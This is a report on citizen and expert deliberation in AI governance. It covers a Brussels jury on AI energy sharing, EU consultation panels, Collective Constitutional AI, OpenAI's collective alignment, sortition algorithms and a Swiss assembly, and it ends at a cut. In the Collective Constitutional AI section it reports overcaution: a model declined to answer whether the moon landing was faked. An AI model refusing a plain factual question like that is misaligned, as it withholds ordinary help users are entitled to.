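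The jurors heard from two expert witnesses, a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Members of local energy-sharing schemes could also have spoken, but the organisers left them out. Pop Stefanija and Heyman blame practical difficulties and their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

Jurors wrote short stories about a good or bad future with the system and illustrated them with an AI image generator. They also ranked values and types of household. In one exercise they had to decide which of two fictional households should get electricity, knowing very little about either. The discussion became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity, vulnerability and equity. It left the impression that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve.

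The jury had little opportunity to act on that doubt. During the planning, the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this purpose. The researchers recognised that the question was legitimate, but their project was about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that the process was biased, mainly because there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The jury ended by producing a list of seven principles.

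| Value | What the AI system must do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Guarantee everyone's primary needs |
| Solidarity | Redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people |
| Safety | Cut nobody off without first validating the situation |
| Impartiality | Exclude certain discriminatory data, to avoid bias |
| Privacy | Collect and process as little data as it can while still working properly |
| Transparency | Give access to its algorithms, in common language, so that others can audit them |
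| Justice | Allow users to object, and take their objections into account |

Few people would reject any of these principles, but an engineer could not build a system from them. To favour disadvantaged people, the system must identify them, which may require health and income data that the privacy principle discourages collecting. In a severe shortage, it may be impossible to guarantee everyone's primary needs, and the list does not establish whose come first.

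Pop Stefanija and Heyman make a similar criticism. They had hoped that a jury would offer an alternative to the abstract principles that companies and expert committees produce, but they concede that theirs ended with a similar list. They add that the researchers, not the residents, had identified the problem to solve, and that aiming for consensus can keep a group from learning from its conflicts. They still value juries as a way to bring people's experience into the design of technology.

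The ban on questioning AI was probably not the only reason for the vague result. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, and nobody could tell them. Pop Stefanija and Heyman suspect that a jury on a more mature technology would do better. A more concrete question might also have helped, even with an imaginary system. A poor question for such a jury would be:

> What principles should guide AI in sharing electricity fairly during a shortage?

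A usable version, with invented figures, might be:

> For three hours on some winter evenings, the grid will be able to supply only 70% of the electricity that homes in Brussels need. The network operator must choose how to respond by October. It could cut off each district in turn for just under an hour, limit every home to the same amount, or let an AI system set a separate limit for each home using data on health and income. Which should it choose, or what should it do instead? Who should keep full power, and what may the operator find out about people to protect them?

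The second version names a decision, a decision-maker and a deadline. Two of its three options don't use AI, and the words "or what should it do instead" let jurors reject all three. It also drops the word "fairly", because each method is fair in a different way. Cutting off districts in turn treats districts equally, a common limit treats homes equally, and separate limits could account for need. Jurors would have to say which kind of fairness matters most, and how much privacy they would give up for it. Somebody still has to choose the three options, so the organisers should first test the question on a few residents and ask them what is missing.

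### The EU panels on virtual worlds and AI

In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) examined two panels that public institutions had commissioned. They attended every session of both, took notes in as many working groups as they could, and interviewed organisers. They also listed the experts' affiliations and sorted the recommendations by theme.

The European Commission convened the first panel between February and April 2023. It brought 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, the shared digital spaces that some companies call the metaverse. The Commission asked what should "guide the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no obvious place for the view that the EU should not promote virtual worlds.

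Participants received mostly favourable information about the metaverse. The briefing document's first example of a benefit was trying on clothes virtually while shopping online. A manager from the carmaker Renault spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed a promotional video from the company without a critical view to balance it. Participants sent questions to a committee of experts and got the answers at the end of the first session, alongside comic replies from an improvised theatre group. In the final session, one participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse.

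The panel made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. Only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. In July 2023 the Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds, which acknowledged the panel but mostly kept its input separate. According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission drew on the recommendations when they supported its own arguments.

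The second panel consisted of 60 Belgians, who met between February and April 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The organisers asked them about the development of AI in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, eleven weeks before the panel first met, so the panel could not influence the law's main provisions. The panel's stated purpose was to inspire Belgium's contribution to the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029.

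More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart found no critical experts from trade unions or digital rights groups. In a session on defence, a moderator cut off a participant who observed that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. The organisers worried that participants had become too critical of AI, and changed the speakers for the last session to "re-balance" their views. By Petit and Oleart's account, no expert had attacked AI outright. The panel finished with nine broad messages, which emphasised European leadership and competitiveness in AI.

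Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution appears to involve a representative group of citizens but never seriously considers their input. They argue that both panels gave a democratic appearance to policies that large technology companies had already influenced through lobbying.

Defenders of citizen panels, including Fishkin and Landemore, see them as a way to give ordinary people a part in policymaking. Their general argument does not address what happened on these two panels, but they could reply that a panel needs a limited topic to finish in three weekends, and that citizens may agree with existing policy because they think it is right. Petit and Oleart accept both points, but object that the limits excluded fundamental questions and that the companies affected had helped to shape the policy. The political scientists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argue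 that deliberation might help people overcome the effects of framing. The juror in Brussels noticed the framing but had no way to change it.

The evidence of one-sided information is strong because it rests on direct observation and on documents that others can read. Its effect is harder to know because no comparison panel received a broader question, and the participants might have favoured investment in virtual worlds anyway. In the Belgian panel, Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups. The word "citizenwashing" implies deceit, but much of what they observed could have come from haste or enthusiasm for technology. The change of speakers is the hardest part to excuse because the organisers made it in response to participants' views.

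### Collective Constitutional AI

An AI company can act on public input more directly than a government can, by training a model on it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgments guide the training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a constitution from public statements and compared it with Anthropic's own.

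A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The team excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The team supplied 21 statements as examples, a third of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

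Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing any that were duplicate, incomprehensible, offensive or irrelevant. They also removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. Some models can now send emails, which makes this a practical question and shows that a technical reason for excluding an option can stop applying.

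Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.475. If 86% of each group agree, it scores about 0.74. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in each group, and about 85% in each if both groups agreed at the same rate.

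*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits the majority's power, since either group could block a statement, but it protects only groups that the software identifies from their votes. People with a rare disability might belong to either group and would have no veto of their own.

The team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". It then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

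| Measure | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating, from people's choices between models | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. The raters also compared how safe the models' answers were. The scores differed by 22 points, which was barely statistically significant. Huang and colleagues call this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

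The models behaved differently in conversation too. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. On questions from political opinion surveys, the publicly guided model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of both conservative and liberal Americans than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the publicly guided model refused to give an opinion more often. This need not be a failure, since people who want an impartial chatbot are not asking for one that shares their politics.

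These results show that public input can change a model, but the team had no direct way to measure how well the model followed the public's principles. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so the voting did not resolve conflicts between principles, and the constitution left those trade-offs to the model. On the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. Questions about trade-offs might have revealed much more disagreement.

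Anthropic had agreed only to a small, experimental version of its Claude model, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) classifies the project as consultative because participants had no power over a model's final configuration. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution for Claude, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. A Lawfare article argues that a handful of employees still shape the design of the leading models through opaque internal processes.

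### OpenAI's collective alignment and the industry forum

OpenAI used public input to revise the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices.

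A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI had trained this model on human preference data, which may have affected how it interpreted the rules, so the 80% is an uncertain measure of support for the rules themselves. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

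Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, explicitly including content about a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

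OpenAI did not adopt two more far-reaching proposals. Many participants wanted the models to produce political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale political targeting was too great. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted to do more research and product work first.

These reasons are useful to know, and they also expose a weakness in the original question. Participants had judged individual answers without considering what would happen if a model produced political messages for millions of people. A participant who had heard about that risk might have changed her mind or thought the risk worth taking. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that participants had not weighed one principle against another. If OpenAI had returned to them with the objection,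 the refusal would have led to another round of deliberation.

OpenAI's staff still make the final decision on changes to the Model Spec. In March 2026 the company said that any employee can suggest changes and that a group drawn from several departments approves them. It also said it was still investing in collective alignment.

Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash have since supported a joint exercise that gave participants more opportunity to deliberate. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in an online Deliberative Poll about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy, and participants could question experts.

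Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. The second is close to market research, and both take the use of agents for granted. Participants were still cautious about using agents for complex medical and financial tasks, though they supported them for repetitive or low-risk ones. They became more open to the complex tasks if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

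Meta hopes the forum will help companies understand what people expect, but its summary lists no product changes and gives no date for a response. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results confirmed the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. That may be true, but the value of a public consultation is easier to see when a company changes its plans. Stanford has announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

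### Promises that outsiders can check

In DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz argues that company exercises have set useful precedents. But she points out that the companies control the agenda, that public input does not bind them, and that its effect is often unclear. She questions whether a process can ever provide democratic oversight of the organisation that commissions it.

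A commissioning body can partly address these concerns by making specific promises before the panel meets. The table compares promises a health service could make about a jury on AI screening.

| Commitment | A promise that outsiders can check | A promise that they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A published question | "Six weeks before the first session, we will publish the question, the options and the date of our decision." | "We will consult the public on the future of screening." |
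| A right to amend it | "On the first day, members can add an option by majority vote. If we object, we will explain why in writing before the second session." | "Members are free to raise any concern." |
| A dated response | "By 30 September, we will accept, partly accept or refuse each recommendation, and name the person responsible for carrying out each one we accept." | "We will take the report into account." |
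| Reasons for refusals | "For each refusal, we will identify the fact, law, cost or value on which we disagree with the jury." | "We could not adopt every recommendation." |

Publishing the question early gives critics time to notice a missing option. Publishing the date of the decision shows whether the panel can still influence it. In the Belgian case, a published date would have shown that the panel would meet too late to affect the negotiations on the AI Act.

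A right to amend the question would have let the jurors in Brussels discuss whether to use AI. But the discussion takes time, and a panel may add a question that its sponsor has no power to answer. At a minimum, members should be able to record in the final report that they reject the question's premise, so that readers don't mistake advice on how to use a technology for an endorsement of its use.

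A single reply to a whole report lets a commissioning body praise the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest. Replying to each recommendation prevents this. A deadline matters most for proposals the body wants to postpone. OpenAI's answer on erotica would have been easier to check if it had included a date for reconsidering the matter.

The reason for a refusal determines what should happen next. If the health service thinks the jury misunderstood the evidence, it can ask experts to check, or reconvene the jury and explain the evidence. If the service accepts the evidence but gives less weight to false alarms than the jury did, it is replacing the jury's value judgment with its own. It may have the legal authority to do this, but it should state the disagreement openly rather than call the recommendation impractical.

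None of these promises obliges the commissioning body to accept a recommendation, and a company could break them without legal consequences. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council as a way to meet the democratic demands AI raises. A commissioning body can also choose to give up some control. Before British Columbia's citizens' assembly began work, the provincial government promised a referendum on whatever electoral system it proposed. In 2005 about 58% of voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60% the government had required. A health service could similarly promise to adopt whichever setting a jury chose, A or B, as long as the system passed its safety tests.

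## Selecting the citizens

Sortition means choosing people by lot. Ideally, an organiser would draw 40 names from the whole population and all 40 people would attend. Everyone would have the same chance of a seat, and the organiser could not pick allies. In practice, most people decline or ignore the invitation. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people and hold a second lottery among those who volunteer, with rules that make the panel resemble the population.

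### From the population to a pool of volunteers

The organisers first decide which population the panel should resemble. For a jury on AI screening, that population could be the patients invited for screening or all the taxpayers who fund it. Many taxpayers are too young to be screened and face neither a missed illness nor a false alarm, so they may care more about the cost than patients do.

Next the organisers need a way to reach that population at random. Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that even official records such as electoral registers can omit immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers. In Germany the municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers have to choose towns before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers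 algorithms for choosing the towns and tests them on data from the German assembly on nutrition.

Few people accept an invitation to join a citizen panel. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 cases in the OECD's database of citizen panels, and nine in ten cases had rates below 11%. Organisers count acceptance in different ways. The UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017 contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the lottery, so its rate was 55% counting those who expressed interest, or 23% counting those who agreed to enter the lottery.

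When the response rate is low, people select themselves before the lottery begins. Suppose 30% of a population is worried about AI, and an organiser sends 10,000 letters. In the first scenario below, 8% of the worried people and 3% of the others volunteer. In the second, far more people volunteer, but the two groups' rates still differ by five percentage points.

| | Letters | Volunteers when few respond | Volunteers when most respond |
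|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 3,000 | 240 (8%) | 1,800 (60%) |
| Not worried | 7,000 | 210 (3%) | 3,850 (55%) |
| Worried people as a share of the total | 30% | 53% | 32% |

If the organiser drew 40 people at random from the first pool, about 21 would be worried about AI, instead of 12. Balancing the panel by age and education would correct this only to the extent that worry correlates with age and education. The organiser could also ask volunteers how worried they are and balance for that, but other differences would remain. The reasons people give for refusing include a dislike of public meetings, doubts about their own political competence, and a belief that the panel will change nothing. Any of these might be related to a person's views on AI, and organisers rarely measure them.

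Spada and Peixoto doubt some practitioners' expectation that better pay and permanent panels will solve the problem. Recent acceptance rates were between 3% and 10% in Belgium and Ireland, which have more experience with citizens' assemblies than most countries, but 44% for an assembly in Georgia, which had almost none. Making participation compulsory might not be enough either, since American trial juries still contain too many white, older and educated people.

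### Quotas and equal chances

Organisers correct a skewed pool by setting quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of seats for each group. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. Quotas usually cover gender, age and education, and often place of residence or political views.

Quotas treat each trait separately. A panel can have the right number of young people and the right number of people without a degree, but no young person without a degree. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible as traits are added. With two sexes and five groups each for age, income, education and region, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from each.

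Quotas also conflict with equal chances. If graduates make up three-quarters of the volunteers but can have only half the seats, each graduate must have a lower chance than each non-graduate. Older selection methods made this inequality much worse than necessary. They filled the seats one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later, without accounting for individual chances. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, examined one such method on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less.

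Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as the quotas allow, then raises the second-lowest as far as possible, and so on. For example, ten volunteers might be available for two seats. The quotas require one person who is worried about AI and one who is relaxed about it, as well as one graduate and one non-graduate. A worried graduate can therefore serve only with a relaxed non-graduate, and a worried non-graduate only with a relaxed graduate.

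| Volunteers | Number | Chance if all valid panels are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried graduates | 6 | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Relaxed non-graduates | 2 | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| Worried non-graduate | 1 | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Relaxed graduate | 1 | 7.7% | 14.3% |

There are 13 valid panels. Twelve of them pair one of the six worried graduates with one of the two relaxed non-graduates, and the last consists of the other two volunteers. If the organiser drew one of the 13 at random, those two would each have a one in 13 chance of serving. LEXIMIN raises their chance to one in seven. It can't raise it further without pushing at least one of the six worried graduates below one in seven. Without quotas, every volunteer would have a one in five chance.

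A real pool has too many valid panels to list, so LEXIMIN begins with a few, finds the fairest lottery among them, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It stops when no such panel exists. In the pool of 1,727, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what it would have been without quotas. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels by June 2021.

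LEXIMIN equalises the chances of selection only among people who have volunteered, so it doesn't help someone who threw away the invitation because she works on Saturdays.

### Cheating, public draws and hidden patterns

Volunteers usually report their own traits, and lying can raise their chance of selection. If one of the six worried graduates claimed to be a relaxed non-graduate, her chance under LEXIMIN would rise from 14% to 28%. She might also take the seat that the quotas reserve for someone relaxed about AI. A larger pool does not solve this under LEXIMIN, because the algorithm raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. In theory, someone who claims the right rare combination of traits can make their selection almost certain.

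An algorithm that minimises the highest chance removes most of the reward for lying, but it often gives many honest volunteers no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

In the ten-person example, Goldilocks would cut the highest chance of selection from 43% to 35% and the lowest from 14% to 12%. On data from real assemblies, it came close to the best possible result for both. Baharav and Flanigan assume that cheats know the algorithm and the whole pool, and admit that this is very pessimistic. A volunteer with only a letter and a questionnaire would have to guess which traits are scarce, though they could easily guess that people without degrees are.

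The public also needs to know that the organisers did not cheat. LEXIMIN suits a public draw because it needs only a small number of panels. In the example, seven are enough. Three panels each pair a different worried graduate with one relaxed non-graduate, three more pair other worried graduates with the second relaxed non-graduate, and the remaining two volunteers form the seventh. An organiser could number the panels from one to seven and draw a numbered ball in front of an audience. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers published 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the chosen panel's number. Each volunteer could check their chance of selection by counting the panels that included them.

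The small number of panels also has a disadvantage. In the example, each worried graduate can serve with only one of the two relaxed non-graduates, though no quota requires this. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, found that such patterns matter in practice. Using data from real lotteries, they left out one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and measured how often each algorithm met it by chance. For some traits, the usual implementations of LEXIMIN and Goldilocks never did. An organiser who forgot to set a quota for people with disabilities, for example, could have been using a lottery in which no possible panel had a reasonable number of them.

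The alternative, MAXENTROPY, makes every valid panel equally likely. It is easy to explain, because the result is the same as drawing names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw meets them all. It produced more varied panels than LEXIMIN, but the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for LEXIMIN. It also failed to find a panel within 20 minutes in 8 of 86 real cases. A slower version keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances while spreading the lottery over all valid panels, and its panels were almost as varied as MAXENTROPY's. If it becomes fast enough for large pools, organisers will no longer have to choose between fair chances and varied panels. Public draws would be harder, however, because with 1,000 volunteers, organisers would need a list of about 10,000 panels to show everyone's chance to within 2.5 percentage points.

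### Replacing people who drop out

Drop-outs can unbalance a carefully balanced panel before its first session. The Brussels jury on sharing electricity had lost nearly a third of its members by then. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared drop-out rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Likely causes include illness, a change of shift or a babysitter who cancels, which people with little money find harder to overcome. Drop-outs can therefore take away some of the extra seats that quotas tend to give to groups that rarely volunteer.

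Many organisers select alternates and pay them to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues estimate from past assemblies how likely each member is to drop out, simulate hundreds of possible sets of drop-outs, and select the alternates who would keep the panel closest to its quotas on average. If the estimates were right, half as many alternates as panel members would restore the balance about as well as having the whole pool on call. But when they tested their method against others on the actual drop-outs from three American assemblies, none was clearly best. In two of the three, a simpler version that gave every member the same drop-out risk did best, probably because the estimates were poor. Organisers who keep consistent records could presumably make better estimates.

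An organiser can also choose a panel that will stay balanced after some members leave. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) designed an algorithm for this. It allows for wrong estimates of drop-out and for people dropping out together, as they might in a snowstorm. It also sets upper and lower limits on each volunteer's chance of selection, whereas the earlier method does not try to equalise chances and may select some people with certainty. In their tests, preparing for much worse drop-outs than occurred generally did more harm than preparing for too few.

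### What forty people can represent

Even if everyone accepted and nobody dropped out, a small panel could miss small groups. In a simple random draw of *n* people, the probability of missing a group that forms a share *s* of the population is (1 − *s*)^*n*. For a group that forms 5% of the population and a panel of 40, the median size in the OECD's data, the probability is 0.95^40, or about 13%.

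| Group's share of the population | Missing from a panel of 20 | Missing from a panel of 40 | Missing from a panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |

A further 27% of panels of 40 would include exactly one member of the 5% group. The other panellists might then treat that person as a spokesperson for the whole group, with no other member present to disagree. A quota can guarantee a group two or three seats, but only if the organisers have thought of that group and enough of its members volunteer.

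Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers should stop justifying panels as representative of the population. They would prefer to use panels to address specific failures of inclusion, for instance by bringing in people whom a parliament or an agency regularly overlooks. They cite an experiment in which even a slight departure from representativeness made citizens see a panel as noticeably less legitimate, so exaggerated claims of representativeness are risky.

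Defenders of panels can reply that good discussion requires the main points of view to be present, but not in exact proportion. This defence works well for a jury that gives reasons and advice, but less well for one that decides by a narrow vote, because chance alone could have produced the majority.

### Extra seats for heavily affected groups

Two seats out of 40 may seem too few for a small minority if an AI system makes most of its errors on that group. EU-CIEMBLY, a research project funded by the European Union, argues that assemblies should go beyond formal equality, because those that aim only for demographic diversity often fail people who face several disadvantages at once, such as disabled migrants. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes the project's three pilot assemblies. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped to set the agenda.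 A national pilot tests different ways of recruiting members. The third brings together people from across Europe who are deeply affected by insecure housing to deliberate among themselves.

The main objection to extra seats is that they give some citizens a greater say than others. Suppose a minority that forms 5% of the population gets 6 of the 40 seats instead of 2. Each of its members then has more than three times as much representation as anyone else. Suppose also that the whole minority opposes an AI system, while 55% of everyone else supports it. About 52% of the population would then support the system, so a proportional panel would probably approve it by 21 votes to 19. With the extra seats, the panel would probably reject it by 21 to 19.

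Whether that is unfair depends on what should be shared equally. Someone who thinks people's influence should match the harm they risk may prefer the second result, since most supporters of the system would never suffer from its errors. But other people also have a stake, including the patients whose illnesses the system would find. The organisers would have to decide how much each stake should count, and so would answer part of the value question before the panel met.

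A panel can hear more from an affected group without giving it more votes. A quota can guarantee the group its proportional share of seats. Its members can also meet separately, as in the European housing pilot, and send their conclusions to the main panel. The main panel might ignore those conclusions, but if it had to respond in writing, outsiders could at least see why. A separate meeting also lets the group air internal disagreements that a single member on the main panel could not convey.

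### The 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends deliberating about AI. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, an association that runs such processes. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the recruitment in unusual detail.

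The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 or over, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter inviting them to an online survey about AI, which also asked whether they were willing and able to attend all four days of the assembly. About 10% (734 people) responded, and 177 of them, or 2.5% of those invited, volunteered.

The organisers then held a weighted draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the panel as close to the targets as possible. Unlike strict quotas, such targets allow some deviation. When a selected person declined, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

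| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0 to 3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were more educated than the respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The draw considerably reduced the share of graduates but did little to increase the share of people on the right, who made up three of the 37 members who stated a position. The assembly had 19 women and 21 men. Most members had jobs and adequate incomes and voted regularly, which suggests that few had given up on politics.

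The survey respondents did not perfectly represent the region either. EPFL AI Center suggests that short deadlines and a technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little. Of those who answered, 87% had already used an AI tool. The geographic imbalance was larger. Jura has roughly one in thirty of the region's inhabitants but had eight of the 40 members, while Vaud has more than a third of the inhabitants and had nine. EPFL AI Center attributes Jura's high share to refusals, replacements and chance. But Vaud's share was already low among the survey respondents, so part of the imbalance must have arisen before the draw.

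The organisers did not balance the panel by attitude to AI, although their survey had asked about it. Among the respondents, 37% felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31% felt negative. The final report compares respondents, volunteers and members by canton, education and politics, but not by attitude to AI, which matters more for this subject than canton. Readers therefore can't tell whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more willing to give up two weekends.

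The assembly chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, some for society at large and some for politicians. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for works made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. Members asked that people remain free not to use AI, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Another proposal asks for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. Survey results suggest that this proposal was not simply due to the influence of EPFL, the organiser, although one of its professors gave the introductory lecture. Before anyone at EPFL spoke to them, 57% of survey respondents had expressed high trust in universities, and members afterwards rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

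The website of EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the members as "randomly selected citizens of Romandie representing the diversity of the population". The final report makes the more careful claim that the panel was as diverse and representative as practical constraints allowed. The figures fit the report's description better, because the panel varied in age, education and politics but came from the 2.5% of invited people who were willing to spend four days on the subject.

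### Choosing a population for AI used worldwide

The Swiss organisers could define their population by region because most of their proposals were for Swiss institutions. An AI company with users in nearly every country has no such obvious boundary. It could consult its users, but people who never use its model may still lose work because of it or suffer a cyberattack that it made easier. It could consult the citizens of its home country, whose laws it must obey. When a company consults only Americans, as Anthropic did for its public constitution, or only people who can read English, as OpenAI did, it decides whose values will count before anyone answers a question.

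A worldwide panel avoids favouring the company's home country. If 100 members were drawn in proportion to population, about 35 would come from India and China and about 4 from the United States, and most draws would include nobody from Switzerland. Giving every country the same number of seats would protect small countries, but it would give a Swiss citizen more than 100 times the representation of an Indian one. Neither arrangement accounts for how much a country uses AI or is harmed by it.

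Recruitment is harder for a global citizens' assembly because many countries have no reliable list of residents. The organisers of one such assembly used satellite images to pick places at random and distributed invitations there. Members would also need interpreters and internet access, and some would need protection from governments that punish dissent. Landemore and Tang want a global assembly on the pace of AI that would claim to speak for humanity, and it would have to solve all of these problems.

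Linked local panels would let people deliberate in their own language about the AI systems they encounter. *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies networks in which each higher assembly draws its members from the assemblies below it. Keeping the higher assembly representative is difficult. If a country of 90 million people and one of 10 million each hold an assembly of 40, and a joint assembly has 20 seats, equal delegations of 10 would give people in the smaller country nine times as much representation per head. Proportional delegations of 18 and 2 would send nearly half of the larger country's assembly but only one in twenty members of the smaller country's. Self-selection could also increase at each level, because members who tire of meetings will refuse to go on to the next assembly.

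Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next round of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Governments have not yet agreed to act on what such assemblies conclude.

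The choice between local and global panels depends partly on how far the consequences of a decision spread. Local panels are enough to decide whether a health service should accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer illnesses, because a neighbouring service can do the opposite and neither choice affects the other's patients. But deciding how much risk of a worldwide catastrophe a developer may run takes more than a local panel, because a panel in one country would be accepting that risk for everyone else.

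## Selecting an expert panel and collecting its judgment

A lottery suits a citizen panel because, on a question of values, all citizens have an equal claim to a seat. Each member of an expert panel has to be chosen for what they know, so the commissioning body must first decide which kinds of knowledge count, and that decision can change the panel's answer.

### What qualifies someone as an expert

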